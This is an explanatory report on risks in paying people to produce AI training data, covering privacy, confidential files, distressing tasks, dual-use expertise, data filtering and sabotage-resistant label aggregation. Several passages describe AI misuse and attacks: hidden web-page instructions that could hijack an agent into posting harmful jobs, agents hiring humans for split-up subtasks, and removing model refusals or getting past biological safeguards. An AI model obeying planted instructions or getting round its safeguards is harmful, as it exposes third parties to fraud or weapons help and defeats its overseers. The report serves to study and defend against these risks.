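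The source familiar with Scale told The Guardian that tasks don't involve private accounts and that contributors can refuse material they find uncomfortable. The source didn't know of any task that involved ordering people by age, according to Distractify's *Is a Mark Zuckerberg-Backed AI Firm Scraping Your Personal Data?*. The source also said Scale had specifically told people not to use copyrighted work, but contributors remembered only a rule against using AI-generated images.

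Some of this is compatible with what the contributors said, because they were describing public accounts, and a task could have existed without one person knowing about it. The reports of explicit material are harder to reconcile. According to the Greek news site in.gr, the source said that Scale doesn't handle pornography or child sexual abuse material. But a doctoral student who had been promised no nudity or gore told The Guardian they were given audio from pornography to transcribe. Perhaps nobody had listened to that batch before releasing it. Qubit also mentions someone who had to mark body parts in pictures of naked infants. Such pictures could have a medical purpose, but a contributor would need to know their purpose and origin before going ahead.

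Ten interviews can't show how common these tasks were across a platform of Outlier's size. Seven similar accounts make it likely that the social media work existed, and the written instructions would answer most of the remaining questions. The right to refuse tasks probably meant less to these contributors than it sounds, because refusing a task doesn't help meet a quota, and one contributor told The Guardian that "a lot of us were really desperate".

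Scale's point about private accounts doesn't settle the privacy question. A mother who posts a birthday picture publicly has let strangers look at it, but she hasn't obviously agreed to let a paid contributor record her daughter's name, age and town, and her daughter hasn't agreed to anything. The GDPR covers personal information even when it is public. A company without consent can sometimes rely on a legitimate interest to use the information, provided the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh it. The law gives particular weight to children's interests.

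Contributors can also see strangers' information without searching for it. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal details. Someone asking a chatbot about a divorce may not expect a person to read the question. A reviewer could remove names and addresses before passing the prompts on, but if a divorce is unusual enough, its other details can still identify the couple.

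### Real files from past jobs

OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that supplies training data, have asked contributors to upload real work from their current and former jobs. WIRED reported this in January 2026 after seeing internal documents, and *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) summarises the report. Each submission includes the request the contributor received, such as a manager's instructions, and the work they produced in response. OpenAI wanted the actual spreadsheet, presentation or collection of code, not a summary. It also accepted realistic invented examples.

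According to the documents, the aim was to compare AI models with people doing the same work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes the files as being for both training and evaluation. An employer whose secrets are in the files will object to either use, because the contributor breached confidentiality by uploading them.

OpenAI told contributors to remove personal information, confidential data and unpublished plans first, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that this meant "putting a lot of trust in its contractors" to decide what was confidential. Even an honest person can find that difficult. A hospital buyer could delete the hospital's name and every colleague's name from a spreadsheet but leave the price the hospital negotiated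 for heart valves, which would be valuable to a rival supplier. Replacing the prices with invented ones would protect the hospital and keep the arithmetic intact. People can also forget about hidden columns, deleted sentences in tracked changes, and old versions of code that still contain a password.

American law protects information as a trade secret if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it had reason to know that the person supplying it was breaking a duty of confidence. OpenAI's instructions might help it show that it didn't want any secrets, but they would also show that it knew contributors might have them. Abdullahi points out that contributors who share even a carefully cleaned document can breach a non-disclosure agreement with the employer that owns it.

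A file's provenance, the record of where it came from and whether the person supplying it had the right to share it, is very hard to check after the upload. Software can compare a submission with public documents, but OpenAI has no copy of a hospital's private spreadsheet to compare it with. The hospital could recognise the file but will probably never see it. Contributors who clean a file for privacy also make it harder to trace, because they remove the logo, author's name and dates that an investigator would need to find the owner. A stolen spreadsheet can then look the same as a well-made invented one. If the developer trains on the file, the only remaining evidence may be whatever the platform recorded at the time.

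So the platform has to ask about permission before it accepts anything. It could require the owner's written permission for real files, and ask contributors who don't have it to rebuild the problem with an imaginary company, as Mercor does with its simulated workplaces. A signed statement from the contributor is easier to get, but it mostly determines who is blamed, since a person willing to copy a former employer's files will probably sign it too.

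OpenAI evidently understands how hard it is to remove all the personal information. According to Abdullahi, it also considered getting data from companies that had shut down, but dropped the idea because of this concern. Yet it asked individual contributors, working alone, to do much the same cleaning.

The market for private working material reaches other professions too. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a journalist describes being approached by a "data procurement worker". Reporting notes may contain things that people said in confidence. Even if the journalist owns the notes, a source who agreed to help with an article hasn't agreed to let an AI company have the whole conversation.

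### Work that has to be disturbing

Some tasks have to contain material that reviewers usually try to keep out. To test whether an agent would help a stalker, a tester might play a jealous man who says he has lost his ex-wife's address. Other contributors label real threats so that a filter can learn to tell a threat from a song lyric. Without such tasks, developers might discover an agent's failures only after release, when a real stalker used it.

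The work can do lasting harm. Both groups led by Qian cite earlier research that found burnout, trauma from exposure to other people's suffering, and post-traumatic stress disorder among people who do it. Much of that research concerns full-time content moderators, whose employers may offer counselling. Contributors on crowd platforms often work alone and have no such support. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, lists the lack of mental health protections among its complaints about working conditions.

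In the earlier of the two studies of risk disclosure, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers from universities and companies, recruited through LinkedIn, published papers and referrals. The designers had no shared standard for when to warn workers. They relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, varied widely in what they disclosed, and often learned of harm only from indirect signs after the task ended. Many thought that telling workers more about the risks would make the data worse. Designers who agree to be interviewed about workers' well-being are probably more conscientious than average, so ordinary practice may be worse.

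University researchers usually need approval from an ethics board before they experiment on people, but Qian and colleagues explain that these boards have no authority over much of the work people do to train AI. A company that doesn't plan to publish may use an internal review that outsiders can't see, or none at all. A university project may also count as data collection rather than research on people, even if workers spend hours reading about self-harm.

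In the co-design study, Qian and colleagues asked 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three platform representatives to help design better warnings. The sessions lasted about an hour and were held separately so that workers could speak freely. Participants first described a real task and their ideal warning, then criticised mock-ups that varied in how detailed the warning was, how much choice the worker had and how much help the designer got. In some mock-ups, an AI tool suggested a warning for the designer to accept. Workers' choices ranged from no way to opt out to filters for particular subjects, such as cyberbullying.

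The workers wanted clear, specific warnings that they could act on. Some designers feared that details would put people off, and the platform representatives wanted to protect workers without intervening too much or reducing participation. Three representatives can't speak for the whole industry, and the sessions recorded what people wanted but didn't test whether the warnings reduced distress. The same paper notes that warnings on social media may make some people more anxious beforehand, especially those with a history of trauma.

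The designers worry that an honest warning will make recruitment harder. If 30% of people decline after reading it, a designer who needs 100 participants has to approach about 143. That extra recruiting is a much smaller burden than a lost week of sleep, and fewer people will give up halfway. However, the people who decline may be the ones who find threats most frightening, so the filter might learn from participants who rate threats as milder than most people would. The designer could reduce this bias by offering a version with only brief or moderate examples and comparing the answers of people who chose each version.

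A fair arrangement would begin with a specific warning and a mild sample, and let people stop halfway and keep the money they had earned. *Locating Risk* lists methods other researchers have proposed that platforms can use to make the material easier to bear, including showing images in grey, blurring them and muting the sound. One proposal is to have people play Tetris afterwards, because the game may interrupt visual flashbacks. Paid breaks and access to counselling cost more, but a developer that needs people to read threats all day should budget for them.

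### Harm that no single task reveals

A client can hide a harmful project by dividing it into small tasks. For example, a man trying to find a former partner who has moved away and changed her name could ask one contributor to match faces across two sets of photographs, and another to work out the town from the shop signs behind one of the people. A third could list who comments most often on a profile, and a fourth could write a friendly message asking whether a parcel should go to the old address or the new one. Each task resembles ordinary training work, so none of the contributors would have much reason to object. Somebody planning a weapon or a computer break-in could divide the work in the same way.

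A reviewer who saw the tasks one at a time would approve all four, but one who saw them together, with the client's name, would probably ask what they were for. A platform could therefore review whole projects, asking each client how the tasks fit together and checking the combined results of a small trial. The labels that Outlier contributors gave to names, places and relationships would also reveal more together than separately, although nothing in the reporting suggests that a client used them to trace anybody. If a client puts each task on a different platform, reviewing whole projects would work only if competing platforms shared information about their customers, which they have little commercial reason to do.

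Secrecy about a project's purpose is a problem even when a contributor sees the complete task. Dias describes a 2024 project that asked people in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico to sell pictures of children aged up to 17. People earned $2 to $20 for ten videos of a child doing something such as kicking a ball or blowing out candles. These videos could help a car recognise a child running into the road, or help a program generate fake videos of children. Many parents would agree to the first use but refuse the second. Appen, the platform, did not answer questions about the purpose, the clients or the privacy of the data.

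Outlier doesn't reveal its clients either, though AlgorithmWatch found documents indicating that Google and Meta are among them. Secrecy can be reasonable, because a developer may not want competitors to know what its next model will do, and contributors who know whose chatbot they're rating may rate it too generously or too harshly. But a platform could still disclose a project's general purpose. It could say that a project trains a face recognition system for a police force without naming the force, and let contributors opt out of military work or images of children. For the most sensitive projects, an outside reviewer could learn the client's name under a confidentiality agreement and tell contributors whether the description was accurate.

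### When an AI agent posts the task

Client vetting assumes that a person or company wrote the request. RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, hire people directly and pay them through an account that holds the money until the work is done. The jobs range from deliveries to following Instagram pages. They aren't AI training, but they raise the same question of who should check a task before someone does it. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 posts publicly visible on 20 February.

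They found that 99 of the 303 posts (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software rather than through the website. This doesn't prove that an AI agent wrote them, since a person can use those channels too. Software can also operate the website like a person, so the number of automated posts may be higher. The marketplace's records listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the posts, including all 99 from the software channels, so anyone accepting a job had no reliable way to know whether the client was a person or software.

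Mehta and Deshkumar separately judged whether each post raised a security concern. They disagreed about 24 and discussed those, counting a post as harmless if they still couldn't agree. The suspicious posts fell into six groups:

- fraud involving accounts and passwords
- impersonation
- gathering information about targets
- manipulating social media
- getting around login checks
- abusing referral schemes

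The median pay across the marketplace was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the posts offered less than $10. The median post received 29 applications.

The two researchers then tried seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 posts with only one mistake. They concluded that basic screening was feasible and that the marketplace didn't have it. The result is encouraging, but they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 posts, so it doesn't show how well the rules would work on new ones. Clients whose posts were blocked would also learn to reword them. A rule that flags requests to share a password would miss all four tasks in the search for the former partner.

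This kind of abuse also predates AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier studies that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk or manipulating social media. Agents may make such hiring faster, but the 303 posts don't show that agents have made it more common.

However, agents may make divided tasks more common, because they normally work by splitting a job into parts. One account in the study, called "Cursor Agent", appeared to be a coding assistant posting parts of a larger job, although the researchers couldn't rule out that a person was behind it. In such a case, there may be no intent to hide anything, and the agent's owner may not even know that it has hired someone. A marketplace could require a verified person or company to answer for every agent. It could also keep each agent's original instructions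 so that a reviewer can compare them with the tasks the agent posts.

Even that wouldn't be enough if an attacker had taken control of the agent. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how hidden instructions, for example in a web page that an agent reads, could make it post harmful jobs, though they saw no case of this on RentAHuman.ai. The verified owner would be innocent and the original instructions would look fine, so the marketplace would have to recognise the danger from the posts themselves or ask the owner to approve them first.

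## Dangerous knowledge from legitimate experts

Identity checks establish who a contributor is, but they do not limit what an agent could learn from that person. For example, a virologist with a genuine doctorate, a clean record and no wish to hurt anyone might explain why a certain kind of experiment keeps failing and how to rescue it. Her explanation is true, and she has every right to share it. If the experiment is also a step towards a biological weapon, her passport, interview and criminal record will not reveal the problem. Her good credentials increase the risk slightly, because an expert's advice is more likely to work. The same problem arises with some chemists, nuclear engineers and penetration testers.

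### Why developers hire them anyway

A developer that excluded these experts would have trouble finding out how dangerous its model was. An expert can judge whether a model's instructions about a pathogen would work, while someone without training can see only that they sound confident. Experts can also help teach the model when to refuse by marking where ordinary advice becomes help with a weapon. A model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to a hospital, but one that answers them all may help an attacker.

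Contributors normally correct the model's mistakes, but a virologist who finds a mistake in dangerous instructions should leave it uncorrected, because her correction could supply what an attacker is missing. She can score how much the answer would help an attacker without writing a better one. If the aim is to teach the model to refuse, the ideal answer is a refusal and contains nothing hazardous. Rubrics need more care, because a list of everything a complete answer must contain is almost the answer itself.

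An expert's identity matters when the model could teach them something dangerous. A tester may work with a version that has its safeguards switched off, or may find a way around them. Biosecurity bug bounties, for example, pay outsiders to get past a model's biological safeguards. OpenAI limited its 2025 bounty to testers it had invited or approved, and required confidentiality. Such vetting limits who sees dangerous answers, but it doesn't make testers' own written explanations safer to train on.

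### Rules for questions and tasks

Most of the published rules come from projects that test models rather than train them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. Contributors had to give their name and institution for accountability, but the project still prohibited content related to weapons of mass destruction, no matter who submitted it.

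The public invitation, CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, was blunter: "Do not submit questions related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyberweapons, or virology." Read literally, this would rule out all of chemistry, which the finished exam includes, so the organisers evidently meant weapons. But virology is listed separately, which would exclude even a legitimate question about vaccines. An exam with more than a hundred subjects can do without virology, but a company training an agent for vaccine laboratories needs it.

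Contributors apply this rule first, and one who misjudges it submits a dangerous question with a detailed solution. Before human review, the project tried each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. According to Phan and colleagues, more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models couldn't answer. A forbidden question would therefore have reached the companies running those models before any reviewer could stop it. The forbidden questions that reached reviewers would be those the models couldn't yet answer, which are the most important to keep from the models.

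The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) had to include questions close to dangerous knowledge in order to measure it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides knowledge into general science, expert knowledge closely related to weapons, and instructions for the weapons themselves. The benchmark's 4,157 multiple-choice questions come from the second group. The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. The benchmark cost over $200,000, or at least $48 a question, so the team could afford to have each question reviewed several times.

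The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team tried to erase the knowledge. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a model's dangerous knowledge by asking only about nearby topics, at least with multiple-choice questions.

Li and colleagues were stricter with the source material. The 24,453 biology documents behind the benchmark go only to people who register, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Registration records who has the files but gives little control over what happens to them afterwards.

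The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments, the kind of knowledge the virologist above was sharing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess an AI model called Beam, describes the test as excluding explicitly hazardous material. The knowledge it covers can still have harmful uses, because the skill of fixing a failed experiment with one virus carries over to others.

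METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, asked the public for hacking and cybercrime tasks. The one hard safety requirement in METR's *Desiderata*, its guide for task writers, is that the agent must not do anything dangerous, illegal or unethical in the real world. METR prefers harmless tasks that need the same abilities as dangerous ones. For example, the agent can find and fix a weakness in a copy of a website on an isolated machine instead of attacking the live site. It can also remove one model's refusal to discuss mathematics instead of another's refusal to help with crime, so success produces only a model that will discuss mathematics.

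The guide sets many requirements for tasks but none for the backgrounds of the people who write them. This is defensible when the finished task is harmless regardless of who wrote it. It works much less well when the task is used for training, because an agent that has practised removing a refusal to discuss mathematics can presumably remove other refusals too.

An earlier public call, which METR marked as out of date in March 2024, asked people in capital letters to keep tasks and solutions out of training data. METR mainly wanted to stop models from memorising the answers, but the request also makes sense for safety, because a hacking task that software can score automatically can be turned into a practice environment with few changes. METR offered a base price of $3,000 for a job that would take a $100-an-hour engineer ten hours. It also offered a possible bonus that depended partly on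 relevance to real threats, which encouraged people to write realistic tasks.

### Graded access to biological data

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) call for controls on the data used to train AI models for biology. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. According to Lawfare, which interviewed some of the proposal's creators, the levels run from 0 to 4 and depend on what a model could do with the data, not on which pathogen it came from.

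That choice is sensible because a list of feared pathogens would have missed the mousepox experiment described earlier, which began with a mild mouse virus. Such a list would also restrict harmless facts about smallpox.

The strictest controls would apply to a narrow class of new data, mainly measurements that link a change in a virus's genes to how it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that biological models depend heavily on such data, and some evidence supports this. ESM3, a model of proteins, did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of genomes, showed a similar weakness.

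The objection is that doctors may need the same data urgently. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that the access levels might have restricted much of the early research on the new virus, including studies of how mutations affected its ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. An emergency procedure could release such data quickly to vaccine researchers, but someone would have to set it up and test it before the next outbreak.

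A platform could sort submissions the same way and let only a small evaluation team see the virologist's advice on rescuing a risky experiment.

| Project | Purpose | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Evaluation | Ban on weapons content and virology | Models receive questions before reviewers do |
| WMDP | Evaluation and removing knowledge | Experts remove sensitive questions | The public questions still point to nearby topics |
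| Virology Capabilities Test | Evaluation | No explicitly hazardous material | Troubleshooting skill can serve an attacker |
| METR's tasks | Evaluation | No real-world harm, and harmless substitutes | Training on the substitutes could teach the same ability |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Testing safeguards | Approved testers and confidentiality | Vetting doesn't make testers' knowledge safe to train on |
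| Biosecurity Data Levels | Training | Stricter access to more dangerous data | Delay in an emergency |

### Where the law already draws a line

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about designing and making them, producing the special nuclear material they need, and using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have hardly tested the limits of this restriction. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping The Progressive magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

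A platform can ask a hospital for permission to use its prices, but a retired weapons physicist has no manager who can simply approve the release of nuclear secrets. A reviewer without a security clearance often can't tell whether the physicist's submission contains secrets, partly because the detailed guides to what is secret can be secret themselves. The safest policy is to refuse anything about weapons design and leave that part of testing to government specialists.

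Export law covers a much wider range of technology. The Export Administration Regulations mainly cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military ones. Under both, sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national can count as an export, even if both people are in the same office in the United States. Permanent residents and people with refugee status don't count as foreign for this purpose.

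If a chemist uploads a controlled production process and a reviewer in California on a work visa opens it, the platform may need a government licence, depending on the process and the reviewer's nationality. If the reviewer is in Nairobi, the upload may be an ordinary export. The chemist cannot know who will read her work, and the reviewer may not recognise controlled technology, so the platform needs to check the reviewer's nationality as well as the chemist's credentials.

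Li and colleagues had outside lawyers help assess WMDP against both sets of rules before releasing it. That review was worthwhile, but a question can pass it and still be harmful. Export rules generally exempt published information and much basic university research, so a dangerous result in a journal can be legal to share. The rules are also unsettled for a model that has learned controlled technology and could repeat it to a user abroad.

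### What happens when a model never learns the material

Rejecting a dangerous submission achieves little if the model can easily make up for the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

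Their filter had two stages. Software searched each document for words on a list, then a small language model reviewed the documents that contained at least two of them and selected which to remove. This review took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, the list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the second stage kept nearly half of those, so the filter removed only 4.96% of all documents.

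The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects. They did no better than guessing on a version of the WMDP biology questions that didn't let them compare the possible answers. Filtering also lowered their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training worked slightly better on those.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on the WMDP biology documents. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo the older defences within several hundred steps. The rival method stopped working even after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology.

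This matters for paid experts because their submissions normally arrive after the main training, at the same stage as the attack. The attack trained the model twice on roughly 150 million tokens of scientific documents, equivalent to about 76,000 submissions of 2,000 tokens each, so a few careless submissions probably wouldn't undo a good filter. But nobody wrote those documents to teach a model, and an expert paid to explain exactly what the model gets wrong might teach it far more per page. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the effort of building a dangerous dataset and its effect in training is poorly understood. They expect a shortage of good data to be a serious obstacle for attackers, but a developer that pays experts to write such data and then fails to protect it could remove that obstacle.

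A more basic weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still answer well when researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web may therefore find what its training left out. Adding the rival method helped the models resist using supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood supplied passages and further training together.

The experiment was also limited to small, text-only models with no training as chat assistants. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP biology questions, so the results don't show how well filtering would work on a much more capable model. The tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out an attack.

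Filtering seems to work better on facts than on habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, without relying on any particular document. A filter that removes a virologist's dangerous facts may therefore do little to keep a model from picking up a con artist's manner, and the developer would still need examples that teach the model to refuse.

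The researchers also tried replacing dangerous biology with deliberately false biology. This worked no better than leaving the subject out, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. Paying experts to write plausible but false biology is therefore not an obvious alternative to rejecting the dangerous knowledge they submit.

The rejected material needs protection too. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out. If a platform kept the submissions that were too dangerous to use, an attacker could find them all in one place. The platform should delete them unless it needs them as evidence or for a private test.

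### Whether models need expert teachers

One objection to this screening is that models acquire dangerous abilities anyway, from public text and practice. Developers were already worried about this in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

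More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* placed Beam among the highest-scoring models on the Virology Capabilities Test. The report used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that have no images, and gave the human experts' score on these as 21.1%. A high score shows that a model has practical knowledge many experts lack. But the objection depends on where the model got that knowledge, and published test scores can't show whether it came from old papers, paid contributors or somewhere else.

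The objection is strongest for hacking. A program can check in seconds whether an agent broke into a practice machine, so the agent can try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that work. Turning away a penetration tester's recordings might slow this learning but probably wouldn't stop it. Biology has no equally quick test. Cells take days to grow, and experiments fail for reasons nobody wrote down.

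Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied how much models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The main goal was to complete three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

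Four people with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With a success rate of only 6.6% among people without access, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

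The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% grew the cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and a larger share reached 21 of the 22 recorded steps. The researchers later pooled the data and estimated that a person with access to the models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made people less successful or more than twice as successful.

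The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn practical skills better by watching someone work than by reading. If they are right, a recording of a contributor doing skilled laboratory work could be more sensitive than a written list of facts, because it would give an agent the practical knowledge that the models in the trial had trouble conveying.

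The trial doesn't show how much 2026 models would help, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

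### Screening the source or guarding the finished model

Screening submissions helps most when the knowledge is unpublished, few people have it, and the developer plans to release the model for anyone to download. After such a release, the developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Rejecting the virologist's unpublished method for getting a risky experiment to work could then offer real protection, if nobody else has submitted it.

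A developer that runs the model on its own computers can block dangerous requests and decide who gets which abilities. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposes matching access to a tool's risk level, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them. Identity checks are more useful here than with the virologist, because the danger now depends on who is asking. This approach suits hacking in particular, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers and an agent can learn them by practice.

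Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users a model from which the developer has erased dangerous knowledge, and giving approved users the full version. Their erasing method cut one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, when guessing would give 25%, and its general knowledge score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Two versions are necessary because the method also erased much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which a medical student or network administrator would need.

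Safeguards on a finished model also fail sometimes. Users find prompts that get around refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues don't expect request filters to stop every attack. Developers should therefore both screen submissions and guard the model for the small amount of material that could contribute to mass casualties. For an ordinary penetration test, guarding the model will usually be enough.

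O'Brien and colleagues also describe a use for the weakness they found in filtering. A developer could keep dual-use knowledge out of training, store it in a separate database and let the model retrieve it only when working for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory's agent could then read the virologist's advice, while the public version would never have learned it. If her advice turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer could quickly delete it from the database. Removing it from a trained model would be much harder, and removing it from copies people had already downloaded would be impossible.

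## Checking submitted work for errors and sabotage

The best time to catch a bad submission is between upload and training, because a developer can't easily undo its effect once a model has learned from it. Most of the available checks come from an older kind of work, in which thousands of people put short labels on pictures and text, and the main problem was carelessness. It is harder to check a recording that one accountant made alone in an afternoon, or the work of a contributor who does almost all of it well in order to sabotage a little.

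### Gold tasks and majority votes

A gold task is a task with a known answer that the platform mixes in with ordinary work. Suppose each one has two possible answers, and a contributor must answer at least eight out of ten correctly to stay. Someone clicking at random has a 5.5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance. Ten short tasks are enough to remove most people who aren't reading the questions. They won't expose an accountant who approves every invoice from one supplier, unless a gold task includes a bad invoice from that supplier.

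Gold tasks, which check contributors' work against a known answer, cost much more for demonstrations. Each demonstration can take eight hours, and there is no single correct recording to compare it with. A platform can partly get around this by planting an error in a practice ledger, such as a missing $30 bank fee, and watching whether the contributor looks for the fee or enters an unexplained adjustment to make the accounts balance.

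Platforms often give the same item to several people and take the most popular answer. This sometimes produces no winner, as McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) explain in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*. For example, three people choosing among three labels may each pick a different one. The platform can then ask them to reconsider, pick one of their answers at random or drop the item. Dropping items is quick, but people disagree most on hard items, so the model is left to learn mostly from easy ones. A majority vote also counts everyone equally, so two careless people who tend to make the same mistake can repeatedly outvote a careful third person.

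### Estimating how reliable each person is

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with a similar problem in medical records, where observers make mistakes and the true answer may be unknown. Their method estimates the true answers and each person's error rates, using each estimate to improve the other.

In this model, every contributor $w$ has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry $\pi^{(w)}_{jg}$ is the probability that $w$ answers $g$ when the true label is $j$. Let $n^{(w)}_{sg}$ be 1 if $w$ gave item $s$ the label $g$, and 0 otherwise. Let $T_{sj}$ be the current estimated probability that item $s$ has true label $j$. The starting values of $T$ usually come from a majority vote. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

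The M-step treats the current answers as correct and works out how often each person gets them right. Among the items that probably belong to $j$, it finds the share to which $w$ gave the label $g$. It also estimates how common each label is among all $S$ items:

$$\hat\pi^{(w)}_{jg} = \frac{\sum_s T_{sj}\, n^{(w)}_{sg}}{\sum_{h}\sum_s T_{sj}\, n^{(w)}_{sh}}, \qquad \hat P_j = \frac{\sum_s T_{sj}}{S}$$

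The E-step uses these error rates to recalculate the answers, giving more weight to people who seem reliable:

$$T_{sj} = \frac{\hat P_j \prod_w \prod_g \left(\hat\pi^{(w)}_{jg}\right)^{n^{(w)}_{sg}}}{\sum_q \hat P_q \prod_w \prod_g \left(\hat\pi^{(w)}_{qg}\right)^{n^{(w)}_{sg}}}$$

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Platforms can use a ready-made version from Toloka, a company that runs a labelling platform, which is documented in *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*.

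Suppose three people judge whether an invoice is fake, and fakes are as common as genuine invoices. The algorithm has estimated that one person is right 95% of the time and the other two 60%. If the reliable person says "fake" and the others say "genuine", the odds that it is fake are

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.40^2}{0.05 \times 0.60^2} \approx 8.4,$$

or a probability of about 89%. The minority wins, as it should. The method can even use someone who is wrong 95% of the time, because it learns to reverse that person's answers. A saboteur who lies about everything is therefore fairly harmless.

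A saboteur who spoils only 20 labels out of 1,000 is more dangerous than one who spoils many. He appears 98% accurate, so the algorithm rates him as more reliable than an honest colleague who is right 90% of the time.

According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model assumes that each contributor's behaviour stays constant and that, once the true label is fixed, one person's errors don't depend on anyone else's. These assumptions describe tired people reasonably well, but saboteurs can violate them by changing their behaviour when it matters and by coordinating. The result also depends on the starting point, because the procedure finds only a locally best solution, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018). If a coordinated group wins most of the early votes, the algorithm may settle on treating its members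 as the reliable ones.

Even with honest workers, the gain over majority voting is often small. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan compared majority voting with this method and with CrowdTruth. CrowdTruth also scores how ambiguous each item is, so workers lose little credit for disagreeing about a blurred photograph. Both alternatives were likely to beat majority voting only under certain combinations of crowd size, expertise, number of labels and sample size.

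### What happens if 5% of accounts collude

Majority voting gives good protection against a small group of colluders if the platform assigns people at random. Suppose that 5% of accounts collude, three people label each item, and every honest person gives the right answer. The colluders decide an item only if they hold at least two of the three places:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

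They decide about 725 out of 100,000 items. They would decide 5,000 with one person per item and about 116 with five.

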